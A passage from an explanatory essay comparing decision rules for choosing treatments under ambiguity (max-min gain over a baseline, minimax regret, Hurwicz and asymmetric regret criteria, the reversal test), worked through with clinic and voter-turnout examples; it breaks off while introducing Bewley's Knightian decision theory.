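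| Max-min gain, baseline treats everyone (Γ = 4) | 1.13 | 0.76 | −0.36 | −1.14 | −1.88 |

The ordinary rule did better than both pure max-min and max-min gain over no treatment when the trait's share was below about 0.3, and worse when it was higher. Those two criteria produced somewhat less benefit in populations like the study's, but steadier results in other populations. They still performed well at a share of 0.9, which is outside the ambiguity set because the trait is then 4.5 times as common as in the study.

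Pure max-min and max-min gain over no treatment performed almost identically. Untreated outcomes hardly varied among people with the same *x*, so the baseline's welfare was nearly known and the two rules' thresholds were nearly the same.

When the baseline was to treat everyone, max-min gain kept it at every tested value of Γ above 1. Treating everyone was safe by definition because it was the baseline, but it was worse than treating nobody in populations where half or more had the trait. Minimax regret was less cautious than one might expect, since it treated a larger share of people than the ordinary rule did, and that share grew with Γ.

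### An experiment on voter turnout

For a more realistic test, Lei and colleagues used data from a field experiment that Gerber, Green and Larimer ran before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. Some residents received a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records, with a warning that an updated list would follow after the election. Others received nothing. The outcome was whether each person voted.

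Lei and colleagues built an unrepresentative study from these data. They treated voting in the 2004 primary as a hidden trait and drew a study population in which 67% had voted in it, compared with 18% of the 126,036 people in the target population. They then used the study data to decide who should receive the letter and estimated turnout in the target population.

| Policy | Γ | Share sent the letter | Turnout |
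|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary rule | 1 | 66% | 31.1% |
| Pure max-min | 1.1 | 87% | 32.7% |
| Pure max-min | 1.2 or more | 100% | 33.8% |
| Max-min gain, baseline sends to everyone | 1.1 or more | 100% | 33.8% |
| Max-min gain, baseline sends to no one | 1.1 | 44% | 29.3% |
| Max-min gain, baseline sends to no one | 1.2 | 25% | 27.8% |
| Max-min gain, baseline sends to no one | 1.3 | 15% | 27.1% |
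| Max-min gain, baseline sends to no one | 1.5 or more | 0% | 26.5% |

At Γ = 1.1, the letter went to either everyone or 44% of people under max-min gain, depending on the baseline, and to 87% under pure max-min. These shares follow the order the theorems predict, although the theorems assume continuous outcomes and voting is a yes-or-no outcome.

The letter raised turnout in the target population by about 7 percentage points. Max-min gain with the no-letter baseline lost all of that benefit once Γ reached 1.5, and allowing for more bias made the result worse. Pure max-min did well here because the lowest possible turnout was higher with the letter than without it.

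This result may seem odd, since max-min gain is supposed to cancel uncertainty that affects both options. For example, people who rarely vote are less likely to vote whether or not they get a letter. But as with the clinic that gave a new drug to 40 of its patients, the data don't link people's outcomes with the letter to their outcomes without it. The ambiguity set therefore includes populations in which the same people have low turnout with the letter and high turnout without it, as though the trial had missed the people whom the letter would discourage from voting.

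An analyst who assumes that the letter never stops anyone from voting could exclude those populations. The effect in the wider population would then be at least the trial effect divided by Γ, and max-min gain would mean sending the letter to every group in which the trial showed a benefit.

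## How it differs from minimising the largest regret

Max-min gain compares every policy with the same baseline in all states, whereas minimax regret compares it with the best available policy, which can change from one state to the next. When a treatment might either help or harm, the two criteria can lead a clinic to opposite decisions.

### When treatment might help or harm

For the patients under 40, treatment could change recoveries by anything from −5 to 25 per 100. The clinic's baseline is no treatment, so under max-min gain it leaves them untreated and could forgo up to 25 recoveries per 100 patients.

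Under minimax regret, the clinic treats everyone because that choice has the smaller worst-case loss. Treating everyone loses at most 5 recoveries if treatment is harmful, while treating no one misses up to 25 if treatment works.

The same comparison works for any range from *L* to *U* that includes zero. The largest regret is −*L* from treating everyone and *U* from treating no one, so the clinic should treat when −*L* is less than *U*, which is the same as

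*L* + *U* > 0.

This is the midpoint rule, under which the clinic treats patients if the midpoint of the range is above zero. For these patients the midpoint is 10, so the clinic treats them regardless of what it did before.

The clinic can reduce its largest regret further by treating a randomly chosen share *q* of the group. If the effect is positive, the untreated patients miss the benefit, which costs at most *U*(1 − *q*). If the effect is negative, the treated patients suffer the harm, which costs at most −*Lq*. Raising *q* reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

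*U*(1 − *q*) = −*Lq*, which gives *q* = *U*/(*U* − *L*).

Here *q* is 25/30, so the clinic treats about 83% of the group, and its largest regret is 5 × 25/30, or about 4.2. Cui proves that when the effect could have either sign, randomising this way always makes the largest regret smaller than the best all-or-nothing decision does.

| Decision for patients under 40 | Change in recoveries if the effect is −5 | Change if the effect is 25 | Largest regret |
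|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treat no one (max-min gain) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Treat everyone (minimax regret, all or nothing) | −5 | 25 | 5 |
| Treat 83% at random (minimax regret) | −4.2 | 20.8 | 4.2 |

Randomising does not help under max-min gain here. Treating a share *q* has a worst-case gain of −5*q*, so the best share is zero. The clinic might forgo some recoveries with this choice, but it guarantees that the group will do no worse than before in any state in the ambiguity set, which neither version of minimax regret does.

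Minimax regret still limits losses relative to the baseline if the baseline is one of the available policies. The best policy is then at least as good as the baseline, so a policy's loss relative to the baseline cannot exceed its largest regret. Max-min gain has no corresponding limit on missed benefits. If the range were −5 to 95, the clinic would still leave the group untreated and could forgo 95 recoveries per 100 patients.

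### An option that nobody chooses

Adding an option also affects the two criteria differently. Suppose the clinic with four options could also use option F, which cures 85 of every 100 patients in State 1 and none in State 2.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without F | Largest regret with F | Worst-case gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current care | 50 | 10 | 31 | 35 | 0 |
| A | 52 | 12 | 29 | 33 | 2 |
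| C | 45 | 40 | 7 | 40 | −5 |
| D | 41 | 41 | 11 | 44 | −9 |
| F | 85 | 0 | – | 41 | −10 |

Minimax regret picks C when F is not an option. Adding F changes the pick to A, although the clinic does not choose F and nothing about A or C has changed. This happens because F raises the best achievable result in State 1 from 52 to 85, which raises C's regret there from 7 to 40. C then ranks below even current care.

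Under max-min gain, A stays first and the old options keep their order, because an option's gain depends only on its own results and those of current care.

Decision theorists call this sensitivity to the list of options *menu dependence*. It is hard to see why an option the clinic has rejected should reverse its preference between two others, although a defender of minimax regret could reply that F matters even if nobody picks it, because a clinic that chooses C when F is available might miss 40 recoveries. Menu dependence also allows manipulation, since a committee member who wanted A could get it by adding F to the list.

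Restrictions on policies raise a related problem, because the clinic must decide which policies count as available. D'Adamo describes two possible benchmarks, the best conceivable assignment of treatment and the best policy that the restrictions allow, which can lead to different choices. Suppose a clinic has two equally large groups and must treat both or neither. The effect of treatment is between −20 and 2 in the first group and between 10 and 16 in the second, and the two effects can vary independently.

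- Measured against the best conceivable assignment, which would treat each group only if it benefits, the largest regret is (20 + 0)/2 = 10 from treating both groups and (2 + 16)/2 = 9 from treating neither. The clinic treats neither.
- Measured against the better of the two permitted policies, only the average effect matters, and it lies between −5 and 9. The largest regret is 5 from treating both groups and 9 from treating neither. The clinic treats both.

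Minimax regret therefore needs a reference point too, namely a list of policies. Max-min gain needs a baseline, which D'Adamo counts as a drawback because the decision maker has to specify and justify it, and a different baseline can reverse the decision. But a clinic normally knows what it does now, and may find it harder to say which policies it could have adopted.

### The case for minimax regret

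Manski defends treating only part of a group by analogy with investment. An investor who does not know which asset will do best spreads the money across several. A health service that divides patients between two treatments is certain to give some of them the worse one, but it avoids the gross error of giving everyone the worse treatment.

A clinic that treats a randomly chosen 83% of its patients is also running a randomised experiment, and it can use the results to choose a better share for the next group. Manski calls this "adaptive diversification" and suggests it for centralised systems such as Britain's National Health Service. A clinic that leaves everyone untreated under max-min gain learns nothing about the treatment from its own patients, unless it sets up a separate trial.

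Manski reports that the proposal is controversial because it treats identical patients differently. The reply is that every patient has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, which answers part of the complaint about fairness. Opocher (2026) raises a practical difficulty in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature, finding it hard to imagine a policymaker assigning a whole population at random.

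In Manski's analysis of drug doses, which assumes that both benefits and side effects increase with the dose, a clinician who follows minimax regret sometimes prescribes a dose that the trial did not include. A clinician who used max-min gain with the current dose as the baseline would switch to an untested dose only if it were better than the current one in every state.

Opocher also objects that the states that determine the largest regret are often extreme and implausible, and that minimax regret can lead a clinic to ignore its data entirely. If the clinic records a characteristic so precisely that no two patients share the same value, and it does not assume that similar patients respond similarly, then one patient's result provides no guaranteed information about the next patient. When the outcomes of both treatments are unknown, a clinic using minimax regret would then flip a coin for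 each patient, whatever the data. Limiting how much outcomes can differ between patients can make the data useful again. Without such a limit, max-min gain is no better, since the clinic would keep its baseline for everyone.

Cui gives an example in which more detailed analysis leads to a worse decision. Treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points for both men and women, but the analyst allows for hidden differences between treated and untreated people and so can only calculate a range for the effect. The range for the whole population has a positive midpoint, so the midpoint rule correctly treats everyone. When the analyst calculates a separate range for each sex, one midpoint is negative, and the rule wrongly leaves that sex untreated. The ranges for both sexes include zero, so max-min gain would keep the baseline for both. That would be right if the clinic already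 treated everyone, but wrong if it treated no one.

### When many rules have the same largest regret

So far we have assumed that the clinic knows the limits of each range exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from a sample, so it needs a rule for what to do with every possible estimate. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that infinitely many such rules can tie under minimax regret.

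Suppose a trial estimates a treatment's effect with a standard error of 2 recoveries per 100, and sampling errors follow a normal distribution. The clinic's patients differ from the trial's participants, so the effect at the clinic could be up to 10 higher or lower than the true effect in the trial. Two of the minimax regret rules are:

- treat no one if the estimate is below −10, everyone if it is above 10, and in between a share that rises in a straight line;
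- treat a share that follows an S-shaped curve and never quite reaches 0% or 100%.

If the estimate is 5, the clinic treats 75% of patients under the first rule and 74% under the second. If the estimate is 12, the shares are 100% and 94%, so the second rule leaves 6% untreated even though the estimated range, from 2 to 22, contains no harmful effect.

Both rules have a largest regret of 5. It occurs when the true effect in the trial is zero, so that treatment at the clinic might increase recoveries by 10 or reduce them by 10. Both rules then treat half of the patients on average, which gives the clinic 5 fewer recoveries than the best choice would. Any mixture of the two rules has the same largest regret, so infinitely many rules minimise it.

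Montiel Olea and colleagues propose choosing the rule that randomises least often, since policymakers may be reluctant to give a new policy to only part of a population. Among symmetric rules that treat more people as the estimate rises, most steeply around zero, the straight-line rule randomises least often. In an example with realistic figures, it also had a smaller worst-case regret than the S-shaped rule at almost every true effect in the trial. The proposal seems sensible, but it relies on a preference that is not part of minimax regret.

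These ties occur only when the range is wide compared with the sampling error. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, shows that minimax regret requires no randomising when the range is narrow enough. In the trial example, the threshold is a possible difference between trial and clinic of about 1.25 standard errors, or 2.5 recoveries. Below that, the clinic treats everyone if the estimate is positive and no one if it is negative.

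Minimax regret can favour the status quo even though it gives it no special protection. Yata applied the rule to a programme in Burkina Faso that built primary schools in 132 villages, which the government had chosen because they scored highest among 293. Yata asked whether the government should also build schools in the top 20% of the villages it had turned down, assuming that enrolment does not change too sharply with the score. Under plausible versions of that assumption, Yata found that the extra schools would not be cost-effective.

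Ties can also appear when treatments are judged by a quantile of their outcomes, such as the median, rather than the average. In one such case in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026), a rule based on the treatments' success in the sample tied with three rules that ignore the data, although the four performed very differently on average across states.

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) considers a planner who assigns probabilities to what the data can reveal but not to what they cannot. For this planner, minimising the largest expected regret before seeing the data generally leads to a different rule from minimising it afterwards.

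### Criteria in between

The *Hurwicz criterion*, which dates from 1951, is a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If *h* is the weight on the best case, between 0 and 1, a clinic that applies the criterion to a treatment effect should treat when

*hU* + (1 − *h*)*L* > 0.

For the patients under 40, this means treating when 25*h* − 5(1 − *h*) is above zero, so *h* must be more than 1/6.

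When *h* is 0, the clinic treats only if *L* is above zero, which is max-min gain with no treatment as the baseline. When *h* is 1, it treats whenever *U* is above zero, which is max-min gain with treating everyone as the baseline. When *h* is 1/2, it follows the midpoint rule, so all-or-nothing minimax regret lies halfway between the two versions of max-min gain.

D'Adamo points out that this match at 1/2 can fail when the clinic's policies are restricted. In the example of the two groups that must receive the same treatment, the midpoints are −9 and 13, which average 2, so a clinic using the Hurwicz criterion with equal weights treats both. Under minimax regret measured against the best conceivable assignment, it treats neither. The Hurwicz criterion uses both ends of the second group's range, 10 and 16, while minimax regret uses only 16, the most the group could lose by going untreated.

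*Asymmetric regret* is another compromise. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, distinguishes the regret from adopting an inferior treatment from the regret from rejecting a superior one, and gives them different weights. If the clinic multiplies the first kind by *K*, the two largest losses for a group with a known range are equal when

*U*(1 − *q*) = −*KLq*, which gives *q* = *U*/(*U* − *KL*).

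The clinic treats 83% of the patients under 40 if *K* is 1, 62.5% if *K* is 3 and 20% if *K* is 20. If it must treat everyone or no one, it treats everyone as long as *K* is below 5. As *K* grows without limit, the share treated falls towards zero, which is the share the clinic would treat under max-min gain with no treatment as the baseline.

The usual significance tests correspond to surprisingly large values of *K*. A 5% test accepts a new treatment only if a result that favourable would occur at most 5% of the time when the treatment was no better than the old one. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, reports that this test minimises the largest asymmetric regret only if *K* is 102, and a 1% test only if *K* is 970. If *K* were 3, so that harm counted three times as much as a missed benefit, a 34% test would minimise it. These figures assume that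 sampling error is the only source of uncertainty.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example in which such caution increases the largest regret when both kinds of mistake count equally. In a trial with 145 patients per treatment, choosing whichever treatment did better had a largest regret of 1 success per 100 patients, compared with 5 for a 5% test. Tetenov defends strict tests because they discourage developers from running trials of products they know to be ineffective. A regulator that gives more weight to harm might also wait for more evidence. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies asymmetric regret to an experiment in which researchers collect more data if the first result falls between two thresholds.

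A clinic could also give extra weight to large regrets of either kind. In *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) square the regret before averaging it over possible samples. The best rule under this criterion always treats only part of the population, and the share treated moves towards one half as the range widens. Under max-min gain, a wider range instead makes the clinic more likely to keep its baseline.

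### Choosing a criterion

Cui thinks no criterion is best for every problem because the data supply several relevant numbers and the criteria use different ones. These numbers include the lowest possible outcome with and without treatment and the lower and upper limits of the effect. Suppose a drug cures between 20 and 90 patients per 100 and current care cures between 30 and 60, with the two varying independently. Pure max-min compares 20 with 30 and picks current care. The drug's effect lies between −40 and 60, so the midpoint rule picks the drug, though neither choice involves a mistake about the data.

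If the range for the effect lies entirely on one side of zero, all of these criteria lead to the same choice between two treatments. Otherwise, Cui concludes, the choice depends on attitudes to risk, and researchers could ask patients about theirs. That is practical for individual treatment decisions but less so for a policy that applies to everyone. A clinic setting such a policy can instead ask which kind of failure it most needs to avoid. The guarantees below hold only if the true state is in the ambiguity set.

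| Criterion | What it needs besides the ambiguity set | What it guarantees | Its worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure max-min | A measure of welfare that includes everything affecting outcomes in each state | The highest possible minimum welfare | One disastrous state can decide the choice, even if the options barely differ there |
| Minimax regret | A list of the policies that count as available | The smallest possible limit on the shortfall from the best available policy | It can replace the baseline with something worse, and an option that nobody chooses can change the decision |
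| Max-min gain | A baseline that is one of the available policies | Welfare no lower than the baseline's in any state | It can forgo a very large benefit to avoid a very small possible loss |

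## When a baseline is a reasonable choice

Max-min gain can support opposite decisions from the same data, depending on the baseline. The table shows the worst-case gains of the clinic's four options with each option in turn as the baseline.

| Baseline | Current care | A | C | D | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Current care | 0 | 2 | −5 | −9 | Switch to A |
| A | −2 | 0 | −7 | −11 | Keep A |
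| C | −30 | −28 | 0 | −4 | Keep C |
| D | −31 | −29 | −1 | 0 | Keep D |

A clinic that already uses A, C or D keeps it. Only a clinic using current care changes, because A cures more patients than current care in both states. In general, a clinic abandons its baseline only if another available option is better in every state, so several very different options can each be kept if they are the baseline.

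The same happens in the earlier example of an unrepresentative trial. Lei and colleagues derive two thresholds, −5 and 17.5, and max-min gain keeps any treatment cut-off between them. Clinics with cut-offs of 0, 8 and 15 would all keep their own rules, so the first two would treat patients with a trial effect of 10 and the third would not.

The data therefore rule out some baselines but cannot choose among the rest. A clinic needs other reasons for protecting the one it has.

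### Reasons to protect existing practice

Kallus and Zhou describe the usual baseline as the current standard of care, which earlier evidence supports. But doctors can use a treatment for years without good evidence, as Kallus and Zhou's main example, hormone replacement therapy, shows. The therapy relieves some symptoms of menopause, and early studies of women who had chosen to take it suggested that it also protected against coronary heart disease. Doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention without evidence from trials. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, hormone therapy appeared to reduce heart disease by 40–50%. In the trial, the women taking hormones had so much more heart disease that the researchers had to stop that part early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

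If a clinic had made preventive hormone therapy its baseline before the trial, max-min gain would have required clear evidence of harm before the clinic stopped this harmful practice.

A baseline's track record is a good reason to keep it only if the record would have revealed a failure. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses a similar argument, that evolution has already set human intelligence at the best level. The paper accepts such arguments for a trait only if its role and its costs have not changed since prehistoric times, evolution had time to find the best level, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. A clinic could likewise ask whether today's patients resemble those in the original studies of its standard treatment, whether anyone has tried the alternatives, and whether doctors kept the treatment because it was cheap.

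Doctors also tend to know more about the effects of established care than about those of a new treatment. But max-min gain can differ from pure max-min only when the baseline's results are uncertain, and in that case the baseline may be one of the least understood options. For example, current care might cure anywhere from 10 to 50 patients per 100, while D cures 41 in both states, yet max-min gain ranks D below current care.

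A better version of this argument concerns states that nobody has listed. Rare side effects have had decades to appear in an old treatment but not in a new one, so the ambiguity set is more likely to omit something important about the new one. That justifies some caution, but surprises can also be good. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music, so it would have struggled to see what it could gain.

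Changing a policy can also be expensive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better than the units used in the United States, although the cost of switching might outweigh the benefit. But a clinic can include such costs in its calculation. Suppose retraining staff to provide option A does as much damage as losing 3 recoveries per 100 patients, in the first year only. A's worst-case gain is then 2 − 3 = −1 over one year and 4 − 3 = 1 over two, so a clinic that plans to use A for at least two years should switch. This calculation counts the cost at its actual size, whereas a general preference for the status quo would also block changes that cost almost nothing.

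Changes that the clinic cannot undo deserve more caution, especially if better evidence will arrive soon. But waiting can also have irreversible consequences, since a patient may die before the next study is finished.

### Causing harm and failing to help

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) builds this view into its measure of welfare. It weights killing a patient who would have survived without treatment differently from saving one who would have died without it. Even a perfect randomised trial cannot show how many patients of each kind there are, because researchers see only one of each patient's two potential outcomes.

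Suppose that 60% of patients in a trial survive without a drug and 70% survive with it. These results are consistent with the drug saving 10% of patients and killing none. They are also consistent with it saving 40% and killing 30%, because the 30% who die with the drug might all have survived without it.

If a death that the drug causes counts twice as much as a death it prevents, the value of treating lies between 10 − 0 = 10 and 40 − (2 × 30) = −20 points. A clinic using max-min gain with no treatment as the baseline would reject the drug, even though it certainly raises survival by 10 percentage points. The clinic would switch to the drug only if survival with it exceeded 80%.

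The "do no harm" principle is an argument against treating, though people often use it to defend the status quo. If the clinic already gives this drug, any deaths it causes result from the status quo. Yet with treatment as the baseline, max-min gain keeps the drug, because stopping could lose 10 points if the drug harms nobody. The principle also supports giving harm only limited weight, such as two or three times the weight of a missed benefit, whereas max-min gain in effect gives possible losses unlimited weight.

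Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had undergone right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. On average, the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, but it can lead to life-saving treatment for some patients. When they gave harm and benefit equal weight, a simple rule assigned the catheter only to patients with less than a 50% estimated chance of surviving two months and no do-not-resuscitate order.

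They then varied the weight on harm. When the baseline was never using the catheter, they raised the weight to as much as double, and the rule eventually excluded everyone. When the baseline was always using the catheter, they lowered the weight to as little as half, and the rule came to include almost all patients without a do-not-resuscitate order and most of those with one.

A further analysis using more clinical information gives the worst case for each kind of mistake. Using the catheter for almost nobody might fail to help up to 25% of patients, while using it for almost everybody might harm up to 30%. Reporting both figures seems more useful than reporting only the worst-case gain, since readers can then weigh the two kinds of mistake for themselves.

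### Choosing among possible baselines

Kallus and Zhou generally take the standard of care to mean giving every patient the control treatment. They suggest using clinical guidelines as the baseline instead if reliable ones already adapt treatment to the patient.

Choosing "treat no one" as the baseline needs a defence. D'Adamo warns that it isn't neutral, because it builds in pessimism about treatment. When D'Adamo applied the criterion with this baseline to data from an American study of subsidised job training, the resulting policy would have enrolled nobody.

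The main candidates have different weaknesses.

| Baseline | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Patients would otherwise receive it, and good evidence supports it | Doctors may apply it differently, and habit may be its only support |
| Current official rule | Staff follow it, so an analyst can work out what it would do in each case | If staff often depart from it, a policy can beat the rule and still be worse than actual practice |
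| Doing nothing | Nobody receives treatment now, or harm from treatment matters much more than a missed benefit | It may leave many people without an effective treatment |
| Expert guideline | Good evidence supports it, and doctors already follow it | If doctors do not follow it, a policy can beat the guideline and still be worse than present care |

An unused guideline can be a poor baseline. Suppose a guideline recommends option D, but the clinic still provides current care. If the clinic uses the guideline as its baseline, it will adopt D. D is safe relative to the guideline, but in State 1 the clinic would cure 9 fewer patients per 100 than it does now.

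When two baselines are both reasonable, the clinic could measure every option against each and use the smaller gain. With current care and D as the baselines, the worst-case gains are −31 for current care, −29 for A, −5 for C and −9 for D, so the clinic would pick C. No option is guaranteed to do at least as well as both baselines. If the clinic used every available option as a baseline, each option's worst-case gain would be its largest regret with the sign reversed, and the criterion would become minimax regret.

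### The reversal test

People sometimes irrationally prefer an option because it preserves the status quo, which Bostrom and Ord call *status quo bias*. In one of their examples, a survey asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers had much more reliable service than the others. Of these, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% preferred the first group's more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord accept that single studies like this may have other explanations, but they think the evidence as a whole suggests that the bias is widespread.

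Their *reversal test* is a way to detect it. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think so, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect bias, because few levels have this property and it would be a coincidence if the present one did.

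Suppose a clinic prescribes 50 milligrams of a drug. Raising the dose to 60 would change recoveries by between −2 and 12 per 100 patients, and lowering it to 40 would change them by between −12 and 2. Under max-min gain, the clinic stays at 50. It claims only that either change might do harm, not that 50 is the best dose, so strictly speaking it passes the test. But the possible gain from raising the dose is six times the possible loss. The clinic should be able to name a drawback or a risk large enough to outweigh that difference.

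If both changes had a range of −12 to 2, staying at 50 would be easier to defend. Bostrom and Ord accept that keeping the status quo may be prudent when the possible gains from a change are small and the possible losses large. They also accept that people could reasonably reject a proposal to make everyone four inches taller, because it has no obvious benefit and existing clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's current heights.

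Their *double reversal test* also accounts for the drawbacks of the transition itself. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its original level. If it would be absurd to put the poison back, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been worth taking even without the poison.

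The clinic could try the same exercise. Suppose its supplier sends weaker tablets, so the clinic prescribes more of them to keep the dose at 50 milligrams. When full-strength tablets return, the same prescription provides 60 milligrams. If the clinic would then leave the prescription unchanged, it apparently thinks that 60 is at least as good as 50, and it should explain why it would not raise the dose today.

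An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, describes a simpler check. People considering a change should imagine they have already made it and ask whether they would change back. For example, someone thinking of moving to another city can imagine living there and ask whether they would move to their current city.

When the range for a treatment effect includes zero, a clinic using max-min gain with its current policy as the baseline gives inconsistent answers to this question. It would not start treating the patients under 40, but if it were already treating them, it would not stop. That alone does not show bias, because some good reasons depend on which policy is in place. If the clinic leaves these patients untreated because retraining staff is expensive, it can consistently say that a clinic already treating them should continue. But if its reason is that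 the drug may harm people, that reason applies equally to the other clinic, so both should use no treatment as the baseline, whatever they do now.

The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as a dose or an age limit, so it doesn't apply to replacing one drug with a different one. Bostrom and Ord add that it is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to meet its burden of proof. A practice may also reflect experience that nobody can put into words, so a clinic that cannot explain its baseline has reason to investigate it but not necessarily to abandon it.

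### Poor, changing and missing baselines

A guarantee of doing no worse than current care is of little use if current care is poor. Suppose current care cures between 10 and 12 patients per 100 and a new drug, independently, cures between 8 and 60. The drug's worst-case gain is 8 − 12 = −4, so a clinic using max-min gain keeps current care and may forgo as many as 50 recoveries per 100 patients. Lei and colleagues recommend max-min gain when the status quo is already a reasonably good rule, which current care in this example is not. The clinic could instead use minimax regret, or decide in advance to accept a worst-case loss of up to 5 recoveries per 100 when the possible gain is large.

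A baseline's results may also change over time, so a new option should be compared with what the baseline policy would achieve in the future, not with its past results. Suppose current care cured 30 patients per 100 last year, but the infection is becoming resistant, and current care will cure only 15 to 22 next year. A new drug would cure 25 to 40. The drug's worst-case gain over current care next year is 25 − 22 = 3, so the clinic should switch. If the clinic used last year's result as the baseline, the worst-case gain would be 25 − 30 = −5, and it would wrongly reject the drug. The number of patients cured might still fall from 30 to 25 per 100 after the switch, but it would fall further under current care.

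Old records can mislead in the other direction too. If better nursing is improving the results of current care, a new drug might beat last year's results and still be worse than current care is now.

A new disease may have no established care. The clinic could use no treatment as its baseline, but it would have to justify it like any other baseline. Lei and colleagues note that minimax regret can work without a strong baseline, which makes it the more natural criterion here.

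### When some groups lose

A policy with a positive average gain can still make outcomes worse for people whom the baseline already serves badly. Suppose current care cures 60 patients per 100 in group 1 and 20 per 100 in group 2, and the groups are the same size. The table shows the guaranteed gains from three hypothetical policies.

| Policy | Gain in group 1 | Gain in group 2 | Average gain | Average with group 2 counted twice |
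|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 12 | −4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| R | −2 | 9 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Max-min gain picks P, which has the largest average gain but widens the gap between the groups. If the clinic requires that no group lose, only Q remains. This requirement rules out R, which would take 2 recoveries per 100 from group 1, the better-served group, and give 9 per 100 to group 2. It protects whatever advantages the baseline happens to give people, deserved or not, so it may be less fair than it seems. If the clinic thinks recoveries in group 2 matter more, it can give them more weight in its measure of welfare. Counting them twice leads it to pick R.

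Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to concerns about inequality. If a critic objects to an intelligence-enhancing technology because only the wealthy could afford it, they ask the critic whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. Similarly, a critic of P who would not want group 1 to have fewer recoveries should explain why 60 per 100 is the right level for that group. The critic can more easily object that P makes group 2 worse off.

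None of these policies is certain to protect every individual. A treatment can help a group on average while killing some of its members, as in the example of the drug that raises survival from 60% to 70%.

### Updating the baseline

After the clinic adopts a new policy, it could make that policy the baseline for its next decision. Suppose it moves from the original baseline *b* to *d*₁, with a worst-case gain of *g*₁, and later from *d*₁ to *d*₂, with a worst-case gain of *g*₂. In any state *s*,

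*W*(*d*₂, *s*) − *W*(*b*, *s*) = [*W*(*d*₂, *s*) − *W*(*d*₁, *s*)] + [*W*(*d*₁, *s*) − *W*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ *g*₂ + *g*₁.

The total gain is therefore at least the sum of the separate worst-case gains, and this holds for any number of changes. If every change is safe and the ambiguity set stays the same, the final policy is safe relative to the original baseline.

The total worst-case gain can be much larger than the sum of the worst-case gains from each change, because each change may have its worst case in a different state. Suppose a clinic's current care cures 50 patients per 100 in State 1 and 10 in State 2. The clinic replaces it with option E, which cures 58 and 11, for a worst-case gain of 1. Option G then becomes available and cures 60 and 20, for a worst-case gain of 2 over E. These gains sum to 3, but G's worst-case gain over current care is 10, because it cures 10 more patients per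 100 in both states.

The clinic could make the second change only because G was new. If the list of options and the ambiguity set stay the same, updating the baseline never leads to a second change. A policy that beat the clinic's first choice in every state would have had a larger worst-case gain over the original baseline, so the clinic would have picked it at the start.

Clinics with the same data and options can end up with different policies. A clinic that began with D, which cures 41 patients in both states, would keep it even though the first clinic moved to G, because E and G both cure far fewer patients than D in State 2.

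The order in which options appear can also matter. Suppose option H, which cures 51 in State 1 and 40 in State 2, had appeared before E. The first clinic would have adopted H, since it beats current care by 1 and 30, and would then have rejected both E and G because they do worse than H in State 2.

The clinic could avoid this dependence on order by always measuring gains from its original baseline. It would then choose G whatever the order, because G's worst-case gain over current care is 10 and those of E and H are 1. But the clinic might give up an improvement it has already made. If it had adopted E and A appeared next, it would switch to A, because A's worst-case gain over current care is 2 and E's is 1. In State 1, 6 fewer patients per 100 would then recover. The clinic would reject A if it used E as the new baseline.

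A clinic that tolerates small losses should also compare each new option with its original baseline. If it accepts a worst-case loss of 1 recovery per 100 patients at each change, ten changes could mean 10 fewer recoveries per 100. Gains from different years also may not add up. If A beat the original care under last year's conditions and B beats A under this year's, the original care might still be the best of the three today.

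## Inertia under incomplete preferences, and the sure gains it can forgo

Decision theory offers another reason to protect a baseline, besides those from medicine, ethics and the costs of change. If a clinic cannot rank its current care against an alternative, it has no reason to switch. The economist Truman Bewley published a formal version of this idea in 1986 in *Knightian Decision Theory*. The title refers to Frank Knight, an earlier economist who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not.

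### When neither option is better

In standard decision theory, a person has one probability for each state and prefers whichever option has the higher expected welfare. One of the theory's axioms, *completeness*, requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Bewley drops completeness. In this theory the clinic has a set *P* of probability distributions over the states, and it prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected welfare under every distribution in the set. Otherwise the two are incomparable. If we write E*ₚ* for an average taken with distribution *p*, then option *d* is at least as good as option *e* when

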